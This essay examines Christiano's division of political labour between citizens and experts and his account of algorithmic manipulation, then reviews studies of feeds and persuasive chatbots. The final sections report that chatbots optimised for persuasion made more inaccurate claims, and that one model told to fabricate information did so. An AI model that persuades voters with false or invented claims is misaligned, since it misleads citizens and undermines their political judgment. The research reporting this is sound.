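# Thomas Christiano on citizens, experts and algorithmic manipulation

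## What should citizens decide, and what should experts decide?

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher at the University of Arizona, writes about what makes democracy just and how it can work in societies too complex for any one citizen to understand. He holds that citizens should choose their society's aims, while experts and officials work out the means. Aims are the values a society is to pursue, the limits it must respect in pursuing them, and the trade-offs between those values when they conflict. Means are the laws, policies and technical choices that serve those aims. In later work, he argues that algorithmic communication can deepen inequalities of political power.

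### Specialists and equal power

Doubts about whether democracy can make room for expertise go back to Plato. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* summarises his case, most people lack the talent for difficult political questions, yet politicians need those people's approval to win office. The state therefore follows badly worked-out ideas, which experts in manipulation use to gain power. Few people now share Plato's view that philosophers should rule instead, but the need for specialists has grown, since nobody can set a safe limit for a pollutant by common sense. Specialists' knowledge also gives them power that others lack, which is in tension with democracy's promise of equal power.

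In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs restated the problem in terms of incentives instead of talent. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) reconstructs the version that sceptics about democracy now use. Let p be the chance that one vote decides an election, B the benefit to the voter of the better outcome, and c the cost of finding out which outcome is better. A self-interested voter gains from studying politics only if p × B is greater than c. If, for illustration, p is one in ten million and B is $1,000, then p × B is a hundredth of a cent. Almost any effort to find out would make c larger than that, so the voter rationally stays ignorant.

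Christiano calls this a crude version of Downs because it adds assumptions about selfishness that Downs did not make. Many voters care about the common good, so they count other people's gains as well as their own. If the better outcome is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, p × B rises to $10,000 for such a voter. People also do their fair share in joint efforts such as recycling without asking whether their own contribution will decide the result. Christiano still accepts one of Downs's conclusions, that the division of labour distributes political information unequally, and power along with it.

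Christiano defines political equality as equal shares of effective political power, and he allows departures from it only where they leave the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. He applies this test to direct democracy in his replies to critics in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). A society where citizens voted on everything might distribute control more equally than a representative system does. But it would not use an intellectual division of labour, and its decisions would be so ineffective that everyone would have less control. Christiano thinks that even the least powerful citizens probably gain from representation. On this view, specialists are acceptable because they add to citizens' power, so it is important to know what citizens must decide themselves.

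### Aims for citizens, means for everyone else

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano argued that citizens should choose society's aims. If legislators, officials and experts then pursue those aims faithfully and as well as they can, he thought, citizens stay "in the driver's seat" and still have time for work, family and everything else. The aims must be definite enough to guide policy, so citizens have to settle trade-offs as well as list values. They may not choose aims that conflict with the values underlying democracy itself, which in Christiano's view also underlie basic liberal rights.

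Suppose a country wants cleaner air in its cities, where traffic causes most of the pollution. Its citizens decide how much clean air matters compared with cheap travel. They set a limit: no policy may cut poorer commuters off from their jobs. They also settle a trade-off, accepting two dollars a day in extra travel costs for a large fall in pollution, but not five. Economists, engineers and legislators then decide whether a congestion charge, a ban on old diesel vans or cheaper buses would best meet these terms.

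Christiano's argument for letting citizens choose society's aims depends on what a society can establish publicly, not on ordinary people being good judges of values. People disagree so much about basic values and how to rank them that no test of moral competence could win general acceptance. If the state gave some citizens more power over aims based on such a test, others would have good reason to think it was favouring those citizens' interests. Christiano grants that some people think better about values than others do, and that an individual may recognise such a person and take her advice, but he denies that there is a public standard by which a society could rank its members.

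Unlike Christiano, John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated in the nineteenth century. Cerovac (2016), in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, explains that Mill rejected equality both in setting aims and in carrying them out, while Christiano gives experts greater power only in carrying them out.

I see no obvious flaws in this argument against extra votes, but it gives weaker support to a sharp contrast between aims and means.

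People also disagree about who counts as an expert on means. Lisa Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, observes that deferring to technical experts need not be blind, since they know more, but that citizens still have to work out who the experts are and what to do when they disagree. Christiano can accept that disputes about means differ only in degree from disputes about ends. Air-quality scientists share methods for settling many of their disputes, while people who disagree about how to rank clean air against cheap travel have no comparable methods.

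### Four checks on experts

Citizens can safely leave the choice of means to others only if those people do what citizens want and do it competently. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Christiano relies on four mechanisms for this: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, a philosopher at the University of Rijeka, summarises his account of them in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015). In the system she describes, expertise reaches policy through parties, interest groups, universities, think tanks and the press, and it also filters out proposals that conflict with the relevant science.

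Solidarity lets citizens trust experts they cannot monitor closely, because those experts share their political and moral aims and have roughly the same sense of how to reach them. A commuter in the clean-air case might rely on a transport economist who works for her union and grew up taking the same buses. But an expert who shares a citizen's aims can still be bad at the job, and some groups have few experts of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection to rule by experts, that any criterion of expertise is likely to select people with similar backgrounds and biases. If most transport economists live in city centres and cycle to work, commuters on the outskirts will find few who resemble them.

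People with overlapping knowledge can check some of what citizens cannot. An economist can follow part of an epidemiologist's work on diesel fumes, and a party's policy adviser can follow part of the economist's. Each can catch some mistakes and dishonesty in the neighbouring field, so a chain of partial understanding links scientists to legislators. The chain breaks if, for example, only the company that sells a traffic model knows how it works. It also does not protect against errors that people in neighbouring fields share. *Shopping for Experts* recalls the economist Paul Krugman's charge, which some of his colleagues resented, that faith in efficient markets had blinded many economists to the financial bubble before the 2008 crisis.

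Competition gives critics a motive. Parties with different aims have different experts, and each side looks for evidence and arguments that the other has left out. Opponents of a congestion charge, for example, will search hard for commuters it would hurt. But money can buy competition too. Herzog cites *Merchants of Doubt*, in which Naomi Oreskes and Eric Conway describe how interest groups, especially rich corporations, paid for contrary opinions on questions from tobacco smoke to global warming. Such sponsors can succeed without winning the scientific argument, as long as citizens believe that the experts are still divided.

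Scientists monitor whether policies achieve their aims, and experts who prove careless or unfaithful face sanctions, losing trust, political support and sometimes their posts. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who criticises Christiano in his book *Against Democracy*, doubts that citizens could apply such sanctions sensibly. In a passage reprinted in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017) on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares citizens to a yacht owner who leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can at least see whether the boat has reached Bermuda or Haiti. Brennan then imagines unemployment doubling under a Full Employment Party. The party may have failed, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible conditions, and voters would need a great deal of social science to tell which. Likewise, city air may improve because of a recession rather than the congestion charge.

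Christiano's system has a partial defence, since rival experts do much of the judging and voters need only notice what those experts conclude. But sanctions then depend on competition among experts, which requires them to understand enough of one another's work to criticise it. A shared error or a well-funded campaign to spread doubt could weaken several of the checks at once.

### Grounds for trust

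Prijić-Samaržija argues that even if all the checks worked and the clean-air experts chose the best available policy, something would still be wrong if no citizen had any idea whether they had. She classes Christiano's view as "reliability democracy", a term from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a decision is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when citizens cannot see why it is right. Her objection is partly about knowledge, because accepting a decision one can neither understand nor assess looks like blind trust. It is also about democracy, because citizens who must obey decisions they have no grounds for accepting are disconnected from how those decisions are made, and experts regain the kind of authority that Christiano meant to deny them.

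In her view, citizens need evidence about the process rather than mastery of the science. Such evidence could include the reputation of the institutions involved, conditions that discourage lying, and signs that the four mechanisms are operating. Experts would then have what she calls derivative authority, which rests on citizens' own reasons for relying on them. She finds the beginnings of this idea in the 2012 chapter, where Christiano says that policy-makers can draw confidence from the fact that many experts endorse a view, without seeing the underlying reasons.

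Christiano accepted the objection in his 2015 replies. In his earlier account, citizens choose aims and never learn what becomes of them, which he calls "an unattractive picture of a democracy". He argues that citizens must have reasonable confidence that the society is pursuing their aims, and must be able to respond when something undermines that confidence. He had resisted this requirement because he feared citizens would have to acquire some of the experts' knowledge. Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that the mechanisms that keep experts reliable can also show citizens that the system is working. If the science behind a party's policy becomes seriously deficient, other experts have incentives to expose it, and "alarm bells" go off.

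The alarm is a shortcut, a cue that lets a person act on knowledge held by others. Shortcuts are central to low-information rationality, which is Christiano's term, following a large literature in political science, for deciding sensibly with little information because time, money and energy for politics are scarce. Christiano compares politics with driving a car that a mechanic has pronounced safe. The driver cannot explain why the car is safe, but acts on good information if the mechanic is trustworthy. Similarly, a voter can follow a party or a union whose reasons she shares. In surveys, between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic political questions wrong, but Christiano points out that people do no better when asked about the composition of their food or the machines they use every day, and still manage to promote their interests.

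Scholars disagree about whether voters use such shortcuts effectively in place of information, as Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) report in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*. The Cato Institute's *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* states that the evidence does not support the argument from shortcuts. Christiano's own evidence is mostly indirect. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 played a major role in improving the fortunes of African Americans in the South, and of poor whites whom literacy tests and poll taxes had also burdened. It is hard to see why gaining the vote would have helped these people so much if they had no idea how to use it. Christiano concedes that this evidence is not conclusive, and it does not isolate the part that shortcuts played. He claims more cautiously that some shortcuts are good and some bad, depending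 on the institutions that supply them.

People who never look for cues pose a further difficulty. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, discusses critics who see political ignorance as inadvertent: people never think about political information, so they never decide that it takes too much effort to get. Christiano has a partial answer in what Downs called free information, the knowledge that people pick up at school, at work or from friends without seeking it for political purposes. It gives them a first sense of what else might be worth knowing, but someone who receives little of it may still miss the cues.

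Even when a citizen can hear critics' warnings, Christiano's account allows her to conclude from their silence only that the expert opinion behind a policy is "at least not seriously deficient". That is much less than knowing that her aims are being pursued as well as possible. Silence also proves little where critics cannot speak. Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* that expert authority depends on public judgment in a setting where protest, opposition and scrutiny are possible. Warnings about finance were too quiet before 2008, and paid counter-experts can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Christiano notes that people can easily manipulate citizens' shortcuts when citizens are not paying close attention, though he adds that open argument between opponents should reduce the opportunities.

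### Where aims and means run together

All of this assumes that one can tell aims from means. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that many important political debates do not fit this distinction. In a passage that Herzog quotes, she objects that the distinction suggests citizens need to justify only basic aims to one another and can leave the laws that serve those aims out of their deliberations. Her examples include a rule about school bathrooms, which looks minor but can become widely debated. Herzog replies that some questions do fit, such as climate engineering and chemical regulation, where a judgment may require detailed knowledge of several sciences.

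Christiano's definition of aims is broader than Lafont's criticism suggests. The values that citizens choose include procedural values such as rights, so citizens should decide a dispute over bathrooms to the extent that it concerns what rights people have. They should also decide the part of a health reform that settles who is entitled to care. But this reply requires somebody to notice which clauses of a technical bill involve a choice of values, and that takes some understanding of the bill.

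The clean-air case also shows that people often discover what they want only while comparing ways of getting it. The citizens said that no policy may cut poorer commuters off from their jobs. The designers of the congestion charge then find that it would add an hour to the journey of night cleaners, who would have to switch from cars to infrequent buses. Nobody had asked whether an extra hour counts as being cut off, and whoever answers that question helps define the aim. Officials who answer it are therefore choosing aims, but leaving it to citizens requires them to deliberate about means. Christiano's requirement that aims be reasonably determinate does not remove the difficulty, because no list of trade-offs drawn up in advance will cover every case that arises during design.

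Christiano's best reply is in the 2019 article, where he writes that reasonable confidence can help citizens rethink their aims once they see what the society has done to achieve them and what that society is like. Citizens could look at the cleaners' longer journeys and revise their limit at the next election. This lets aims change in light of the means, which a rigid division would forbid. But officials must still fill the gaps until the election, and Christiano doesn't explain in the 2015 replies or the 2019 account of citizenship how they should do so without taking over part of the citizens' role.

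In his Bleeding Heart Libertarians post, Brennan describes Christiano as wanting voters to vote only on values. Christiano's statements in 2015 and 2019 describe a role for citizens and do not propose keeping policies off the ballot, so part of the criticism does not apply. Brennan also argues that bias and weak incentives distort judgments about values as much as judgments about facts, and he recalls that many university students cannot grasp basic questions in political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. This would damage a case based on citizens' skill, but Christiano bases his on the lack of any public standard for ranking citizens, and the students' failures do not provide one.

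A third criticism is harder to answer. Brennan says that citizens need social science to choose between protecting the environment and promoting growth, because they must know how much of one they would give up for the other. The voters who accepted two dollars a day but not five needed some idea of how much cleaner the air would be for the money. Christiano can reply that citizens rely on shortcuts here too, by following a party or union that shares their values and employs people who understand the trade-offs. Brennan's response is that if citizens were good at judging which experts to trust, there would be little need to keep them from choosing the means. This overstates the case, since noticing that a trusted union's economists have been heavily criticized takes less skill than comparing two transport plans. Still, once the aims include trade-offs, choosing them requires empirical knowledge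 or reliable access to people who have it. Christiano acknowledges in 2019 that the knowledge behind reasonable confidence can be very uneven across the population. The same unevenness must then affect the choice of aims.

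## How could algorithms weaken citizens' control over society's aims?

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (published online in 2021 and in print in 2022), Christiano argues that uneven knowledge makes some citizens easier to manipulate than others. He accepts that algorithms may also polarise voters and spread false news, but he focuses on political equality. Wealthy groups can pay for algorithmic messages that many recipients lack the means to judge, and so gain power at those recipients' expense. He calls the argument extremely speculative, because researchers had only begun to study how such messages affect politics.

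### When influence becomes manipulation

Christiano looks for a sufficient condition for wrongful manipulation, not a full definition. One person, A, wrongfully manipulates another, B, if:

- A moves B towards a belief or action by means of a flawed process of reasoning;
- A knows that this works because B is unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it; and
- A and B have conflicting purposes, so that without the flaw B would go in a direction that A does not want.

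Suppose a car dealers' association opposes a congestion charge. It tells a commuter that the charge will apply to every car in the region, although it knows that the charge will apply only in the city centre. If she votes against the charge for this reason, and would otherwise have supported it, the association has manipulated her. Here her reasoning rests on a false premise. The association could also manipulate her by provoking fear or anger that interferes with her reasoning, or by prompting a hasty inference such as guilt by association.

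Christiano argues that manipulation need not damage someone's ability to reason. The association, for example, takes advantage of a gap in the commuter's knowledge but leaves her abilities as they were. He also rejects the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal that manipulation is influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's rational abilities. People often persuade one another with bad arguments they sincerely believe are good, and Christiano doesn't think this is manipulation.

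Political campaigns rarely work on one person at a time, so Christiano adapts the idea of manipulation to large audiences. Objective manipulation is influence aimed impersonally at many people that exploits flaws in their reasoning they are not responsible for. The sender must intend to weaken people's grasp of the reasons, or at least welcome that effect. The attempt may fail with most people, as long as it succeeds with enough of them to be worthwhile.

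The condition about responsibility excludes a commuter who could easily have checked the claim but preferred to be angry. Christiano thinks such recklessness harms public debate if widespread. But it does not threaten political equality, which requires that people have the conditions they need to avoid manipulation.

Christiano also rejects the view that A manipulates B if A does not care whether B ends up with a justified belief. He offers two counterexamples. A campaigner who misleads the commuter but wishes that honest argument would work manipulates her, even though he cares whether her belief is justified. Another campaigner gives her an excellent argument but is ready to lie if it fails. This second campaigner is manipulative, but it is not clear that he has manipulated her.

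In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2023) defends a version of the indifference view that avoids the first counterexample. He holds that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The regretful campaigner chose the misleading claim because it would work, so he manipulates the commuter despite his regret. In the other case, Klenk's view implies that the campaigner manipulated the commuter if he chose the sound argument only to win her vote. Klenk accepts that influence can be manipulative even when it happens to reveal reasons, and that an honest attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it fails.

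Klenk's account fits commercial algorithms well. He regards a company's use of a recommender system as manipulative if the company sets it to hold people's attention rather than to show them reasons for voting or buying, even if nobody there wishes users harm. Christiano's basic condition is harder to apply because the sender must know that the influence depends on a flaw, and engineers who train a system to maximise clicks may not know why a particular post succeeds. His looser test for objective manipulation, which requires only that the sender welcome the effect, covers some of these cases.

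But Klenk's definition depends only on the influencer's motives, so it misses differences between citizens that matter for political equality. If a law professor and a night cleaner use the same attention-seeking feed, both are targets of manipulation, and the definition can't show that the cleaner loses more power. Klenk allows that people's vulnerability can make manipulation morally worse, whereas for Christiano it helps determine whether there is manipulation at all.

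### What the algorithms add

Christiano names three techniques. In filtering, an algorithm selects what each person sees. Microtargeting uses data to find narrowly defined groups who are likely to be moved by a message, and sends it to them. Hypernudging builds on nudging, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their costs. In an example from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, more workers end up with a pension if they are enrolled by default and must opt out. A hypernudge keeps adjusting the presentation as new data arrive, as a navigation app does harmlessly when it recalculates a route after a wrong turn.

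Christiano is not convinced by other writers' claim that hypernudging is distinctive because it is opaque, depends on surveillance and exploits weaknesses in people's thinking. Television viewers don't know how advertisers chose what to show them either, and canvassers have long recorded who supports their party so that they can remind those people to vote. A programmer also doesn't have to exploit anyone's weaknesses, since the same tools could show people views opposed to their own.

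Christiano thinks the scale of the data, the precision of the targeting and the speed with which a system can recalculate are new. A canvasser in the clean-air city might learn that many drivers live on a certain street. A microtargeting campaign might find the few hundred drivers who have recently looked for a second job, and test ten versions of a warning on them by the evening. These capabilities could make manipulation worse, but they could also help campaigners find people whom good arguments would persuade. Christiano concedes that canvassing is far less intrusive, and this may matter more than he allows. A canvasser mostly knows what people chose to tell her, so they have some idea of what she might use to persuade them.

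"Acts do not in themselves manipulate people," Christiano writes, because the effect of a message depends on who receives it. Amazon usually recommends books he has already read or has no interest in, though occasionally one is useful. He imagines needing urgent medical treatment while knowing little about medicine. A similar system, run by someone who wanted to sell him the most expensive treatment, could nearly determine his choice. A conscientious doctor could still explain the options fairly to him, so a patient's ignorance and fear are not enough for manipulation.

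The same holds in politics. Suppose an advertisement warns that the congestion charge will put night cleaners out of work. A transport economist might check the bus timetable and find a real fault in the plan, but a cleaner with no way to check the claim might become frightened and vote against a charge that would have exempted her.

Christiano wrote the paper before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) nor his University of Arizona profile page, *Thomas D Christiano*, lists any later work on algorithms or AI, and he seems not to have published a view on chatbots.

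### Small effects on many people

Even a weak influence can matter if it reaches enough people. A system that contacts N people and changes each person's choice with probability q changes N × q choices on average. Christiano imagines a recommendation that reaches 10 million people, each with a ".001 percent" probability of buying something as a result, and concludes that ten thousand purchases will follow. But .001 percent of 10 million is only 100. Ten thousand purchases would require a probability of .001, or 0.1 percent, which is probably what he meant.

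The slip does not affect the logic of his point, but a hundredfold difference could decide an election. Suppose a referendum on the congestion charge is heading for a majority of 5,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 100 switches would reduce it to 4,800, while 10,000 would reverse the result. The danger therefore depends on the size of the effects, which has to be measured.

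Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, call this pattern stochastic manipulation. Each attempt is unlikely to change a person's behaviour, but together the attempts change what a group does. Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional objections, which concern what one party does to another, from structural objections, which concern the patterns of power and other large-scale effects that many interactions produce.

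They think individuals usually have only weak grounds for complaint about targeted political advertising, because it is unlikely to change any one person's vote and that vote is unlikely to decide the election. They also argue that an attempt at manipulation is less disrespectful to its target if it had little chance of success. Their main objection is that a few skilled people can shift a population's vote by a percentage point or less, which may be enough to win.

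Benn and Lazar also describe a harm that can occur even if the manipulation fails. People may see no point in reasoning with the many fellow citizens they believe algorithms control. Supporters of the congestion charge might dismiss all of a night cleaner's complaints, including the one about the extra hour on the bus, as the product of an advertising campaign.

Christiano's argument is structural, like Benn and Lazar's. They are mostly concerned with the power that technology companies, and those who can use their tools, have over everyone else, while he is concerned with inequality among citizens, which follows their work and income. He therefore needs evidence that targeted messages work and that less informed people are easier to sway. His own indifference to Amazon's suggestions is weak evidence of this because, as Benn and Lazar note, people tend to think that automated influence works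 on others but not on themselves.

### Why work matters

Christiano divides political power into resources for taking part, such as votes, and informational power, which is the ability to find and understand political information and the ability to spread it. If everyone were fully informed about the alternatives, he argues, equal votes and equal rights to speak, associate and run for office would be enough for political equality. In reality, people start with no political information, and getting it takes time, effort or money. Christiano compares a voter who lacks understanding to someone who owns a car but cannot drive it and has no idea where to go.

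Spreading information takes money. Christiano mentions the cost of hiring Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data to target voters, and the common view that the top tenth of earners provide most of the money for election campaigns. People with higher incomes tend to favour redistribution less than people with lower incomes do, at least when those with lower incomes are informed. The aims of those who pay for messages will therefore often conflict with the aims of those who receive them, even if the senders believe they are serving the public.

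Christiano uses a simple model based on Downs's economics of information to explain why some recipients are more vulnerable. People search for information until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. Suppose that viewing a flat costs a renter $40 worth of time. She expects to gain $150 from the first viewing, $90 from the second, $40 from the third and $15 from the fourth, because the chance of finding something better falls each time. She stops after the third, where the gain equals the cost.

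But the renter cannot estimate these gains unless she already knows something about flats. She starts with free information, perhaps from a friend who mentioned the rents in his neighbourhood. Without any, she might expect to gain only $15 from the first viewing and stay at home, even though she would actually gain $150. People with little free information about politics can underestimate the value of further information in the same way, so Christiano does not hold them responsible for failing to look for it.

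The model has two groups, Employers and Employees, who mostly talk within their own group. Employers include business owners, lawyers and other professionals who must follow law and politics to do their jobs. The owner of a delivery firm, for example, has to learn when the congestion charge starts, which vans are exempt and which councillors might change the rules. Her friends know about other areas of law and politics, and she learns from them over dinner.

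Employees do simple work, follow orders and have no union and no say in running the firm. One of the owner's drivers needs to know only his route. His friends and family have similar jobs, and he went to a school with less money. He gets his political information from television, social media and whatever catches his attention.

Free information also includes skills. The owner deals with conflicting advice from lawyers, suppliers and officials, so she learns to judge sources. She also knows enough to see what she does not know, which leads her to find out more. The driver gets less practice and rarely discovers that his information was inadequate, so the gap between them grows. Messages that catch his attention or confirm his existing beliefs are more likely to sway him. Christiano does not suggest that Employers are innately cleverer or immune to manipulation, and he expects the model to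 capture only broad tendencies.

In his 2019 article, Christiano discusses the finding that wealthier and better-educated people do better on surveys of political knowledge. On the crude version of Downs's theory, they should be as ignorant as everyone else, because each of them is just as unlikely to decide an election. Free information would help explain the difference, since they may learn about politics at school and at work without setting out to do so.

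It is less clear that this knowledge protects them from manipulation. The sceptics whom Christiano answers in that article think that citizens who know something about politics often use their knowledge for purely partisan ends. The firm's owner might quickly notice a misleading claim from a party she dislikes and miss a similar one from her own side. Her skill at comparing suppliers may also do little to help her judge a claim about asthma. Christiano's argument requires both that work like hers improves political judgment and that better judgment helps people resist targeted messages. The model illustrates how this could happen but provides no evidence that it does.

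### Damage to the citizen's tasks

Christiano says employees can still recognise their interests and notice when something sets them back. Poorer schooling makes their thinking about those interests somewhat less sophisticated, but they mainly lack a sense of how the political system might affect them. The driver knows that a longer journey to work would leave him less time with his children. He may not know that one party has proposed an exemption for shift workers, or that the council will vote on it next month. He can still advance his interests to some extent by supporting a party that looks after people like him, but politicians respond more to voters who know something about policy.

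Christiano does not restate his thesis about aims and means in this paper, so the connection between the two arguments is a reconstruction. He comes close to making it when he says that people need informational power to form views about their interests and the common good, and to assess whether their society is pursuing these aims. He assigns citizens much the same two tasks in his earlier work, and algorithms could interfere with both.

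Emotional microtargeting mainly threatens citizens' choice of aims. A campaign that sends drivers frightening videos about job losses may lead them to rank cheap travel above everything else, without giving them any reason to care less about clean air. Citizens also need to consider other people's interests when they choose aims, which is harder if the videos make them angry at the parents of children with asthma.

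Half-truths are especially damaging when citizens judge a policy's results. Suppose the congestion charge has cut pollution by a fifth, but drivers receive a chart that compares a windless week after the charge began with a windy week before it. They may conclude that the policy has failed and vote out officials who were faithfully pursuing their aims. Misleading facts can also distort the aims themselves, because citizens need facts to settle trade-offs.

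Filtering could keep expert criticism from reaching citizens, and Christiano's reply to Prijić-Samaržija depends on such "alarm bells". A lack of expert criticism can give citizens some confidence only if criticism would have reached them. If a feed leaves out reports on air quality because drivers seldom click on them, the drivers cannot infer anything from not seeing a warning. A feed can also produce false alarms. Benn and Lazar think the worst manipulation online comes from other users, and that recommendation algorithms direct people to those users because manipulative content is so engaging.

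Hypernudging can change whose aims influence policy without changing anyone's aims or beliefs. A campaign could send well-timed reminders to vote to drivers who oppose the charge, but not to people who support it. These drivers need not reason badly, so this may not be manipulation under Christiano's condition. It would still shift political power towards whoever could pay for the reminders, which suggests that manipulation is only part of the threat to political equality.

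Shortcuts, such as a trusted union's advice, offer some protection. Christiano says that in medicine, most people avoid manipulation because of the network of people around them, not because of their own understanding. But Employees in his model have no union, and microtargeting could make it easier to imitate one. The car dealers' association could set up a group called Drivers for Fair Roads and send an Employee its endorsement. He would then follow a cue from people who seem to share his interests, as low-information rationality recommends, but vote for the dealers' aims instead of his own.

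## Do targeted messages, feeds and chatbots change what voters think?

When Christiano published his paper, researchers had studied microtargeting and hypernudging mainly in commerce, and he acknowledged that scholars disagreed about how powerful algorithms were in politics. He cited *Network Propaganda* (2018), in which Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts argued that algorithmic communication did not yet have an outsized influence. As Christiano summarises their case, polarisation was occurring mostly on the right, among people who made little use of social media. Researchers have since found in large experiments that feeds and chatbots can change political opinions, but it is much less clear that they have more effect on the citizens Christiano worries about.

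### Changing the feed

The best-known early experiments found no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

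Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that a test of this kind could miss an effect that had already happened. If an algorithm has led someone to follow new accounts, she will still see their posts after she switches it off. The researchers therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of these users had been using the chronological feed before the study, and some of them were assigned to the algorithmic one.

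Users who switched the algorithm on became more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift on an index of all the questions about policy and current events was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these opinions.

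The algorithm showed people posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. People who switched it on also began to follow more conservative activists. This could explain why switching it off had so little effect, although Gauthier and colleagues accept that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways they could not measure.

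Christiano counts policy priorities among citizens' aims, so this is fairly direct evidence that filtering can affect the citizens' side of his division of labour. The loss of news reports could also make experts' "alarm bells" harder to hear. But the experiment shows the platform's power to shift opinion, not wealthy groups buying influence over poorer ones, so it is closer to Benn and Lazar's worry than to Christiano's.

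Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, isolated the effect of posts that express hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The study had 1,256 US users of X install a browser extension in the summer of 2024 that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it cut exposure to such posts by about 91 per cent for some people and raised it by 23 per cent for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

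People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals roughly three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. Anger also changed by about five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the colder feelings lasted. Three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. A feed can evidently make people somewhat colder towards their opponents without their realising it, which matters because citizens need to take those opponents' interests into account when choosing aims.

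### Facts and personal details

Fears about microtargeting often concern messages fitted to the individual. Researchers can now test such messages by having a chatbot argue with thousands of people and varying what it knows about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical chatbot moved their ratings 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of those conversations remained.

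Personal information made little difference. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on details such as age and party, which added 0.43 points on average. Telling models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive, while telling them to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so two more claims were associated with a larger gain than the average from personalization.

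Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found much the same in three national elections. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then measured the gap between the two groups on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The gap was 2.9 points among 2,306 Americans in 2024, and about ten points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. In Poland they also ran separate tests of what made the chatbot persuasive. The gap fell from 9.9 points to 2.2 when the chatbot could not use facts and evidence, but only to 8.4 when it could not personalise its arguments, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

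Other work on tailoring mostly agrees. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with Hackenburg's much larger study. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message they agree with as persuasive without changing their minds.

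This is weaker evidence against microtargeting than it looks, because Christiano defines it mainly as choosing whom to address. The experimenters varied what the chatbot said, but did not select people who were easy to persuade. In the British experiments, participants who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A campaign that could find such people would gain nearly six more points per conversation with the same message, more than ten times the benefit of personalisation.

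### True facts, false facts and manipulation

The chatbots often made inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in a typical conversation. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that Lin's chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stay factual.

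However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg's team told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and adding the number of false claims did not improve the prediction.

That complicates using these results to support Christiano. He is concerned with manipulation that works through a flaw in someone's reasoning. Suppose a delivery driver drops his opposition to a congestion charge because a chatbot tells him that shift workers are exempt. If the exemption is real, he has learned something, but if a campaign invented it to win his vote, the campaign manipulated him. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they record only how far opinions move.

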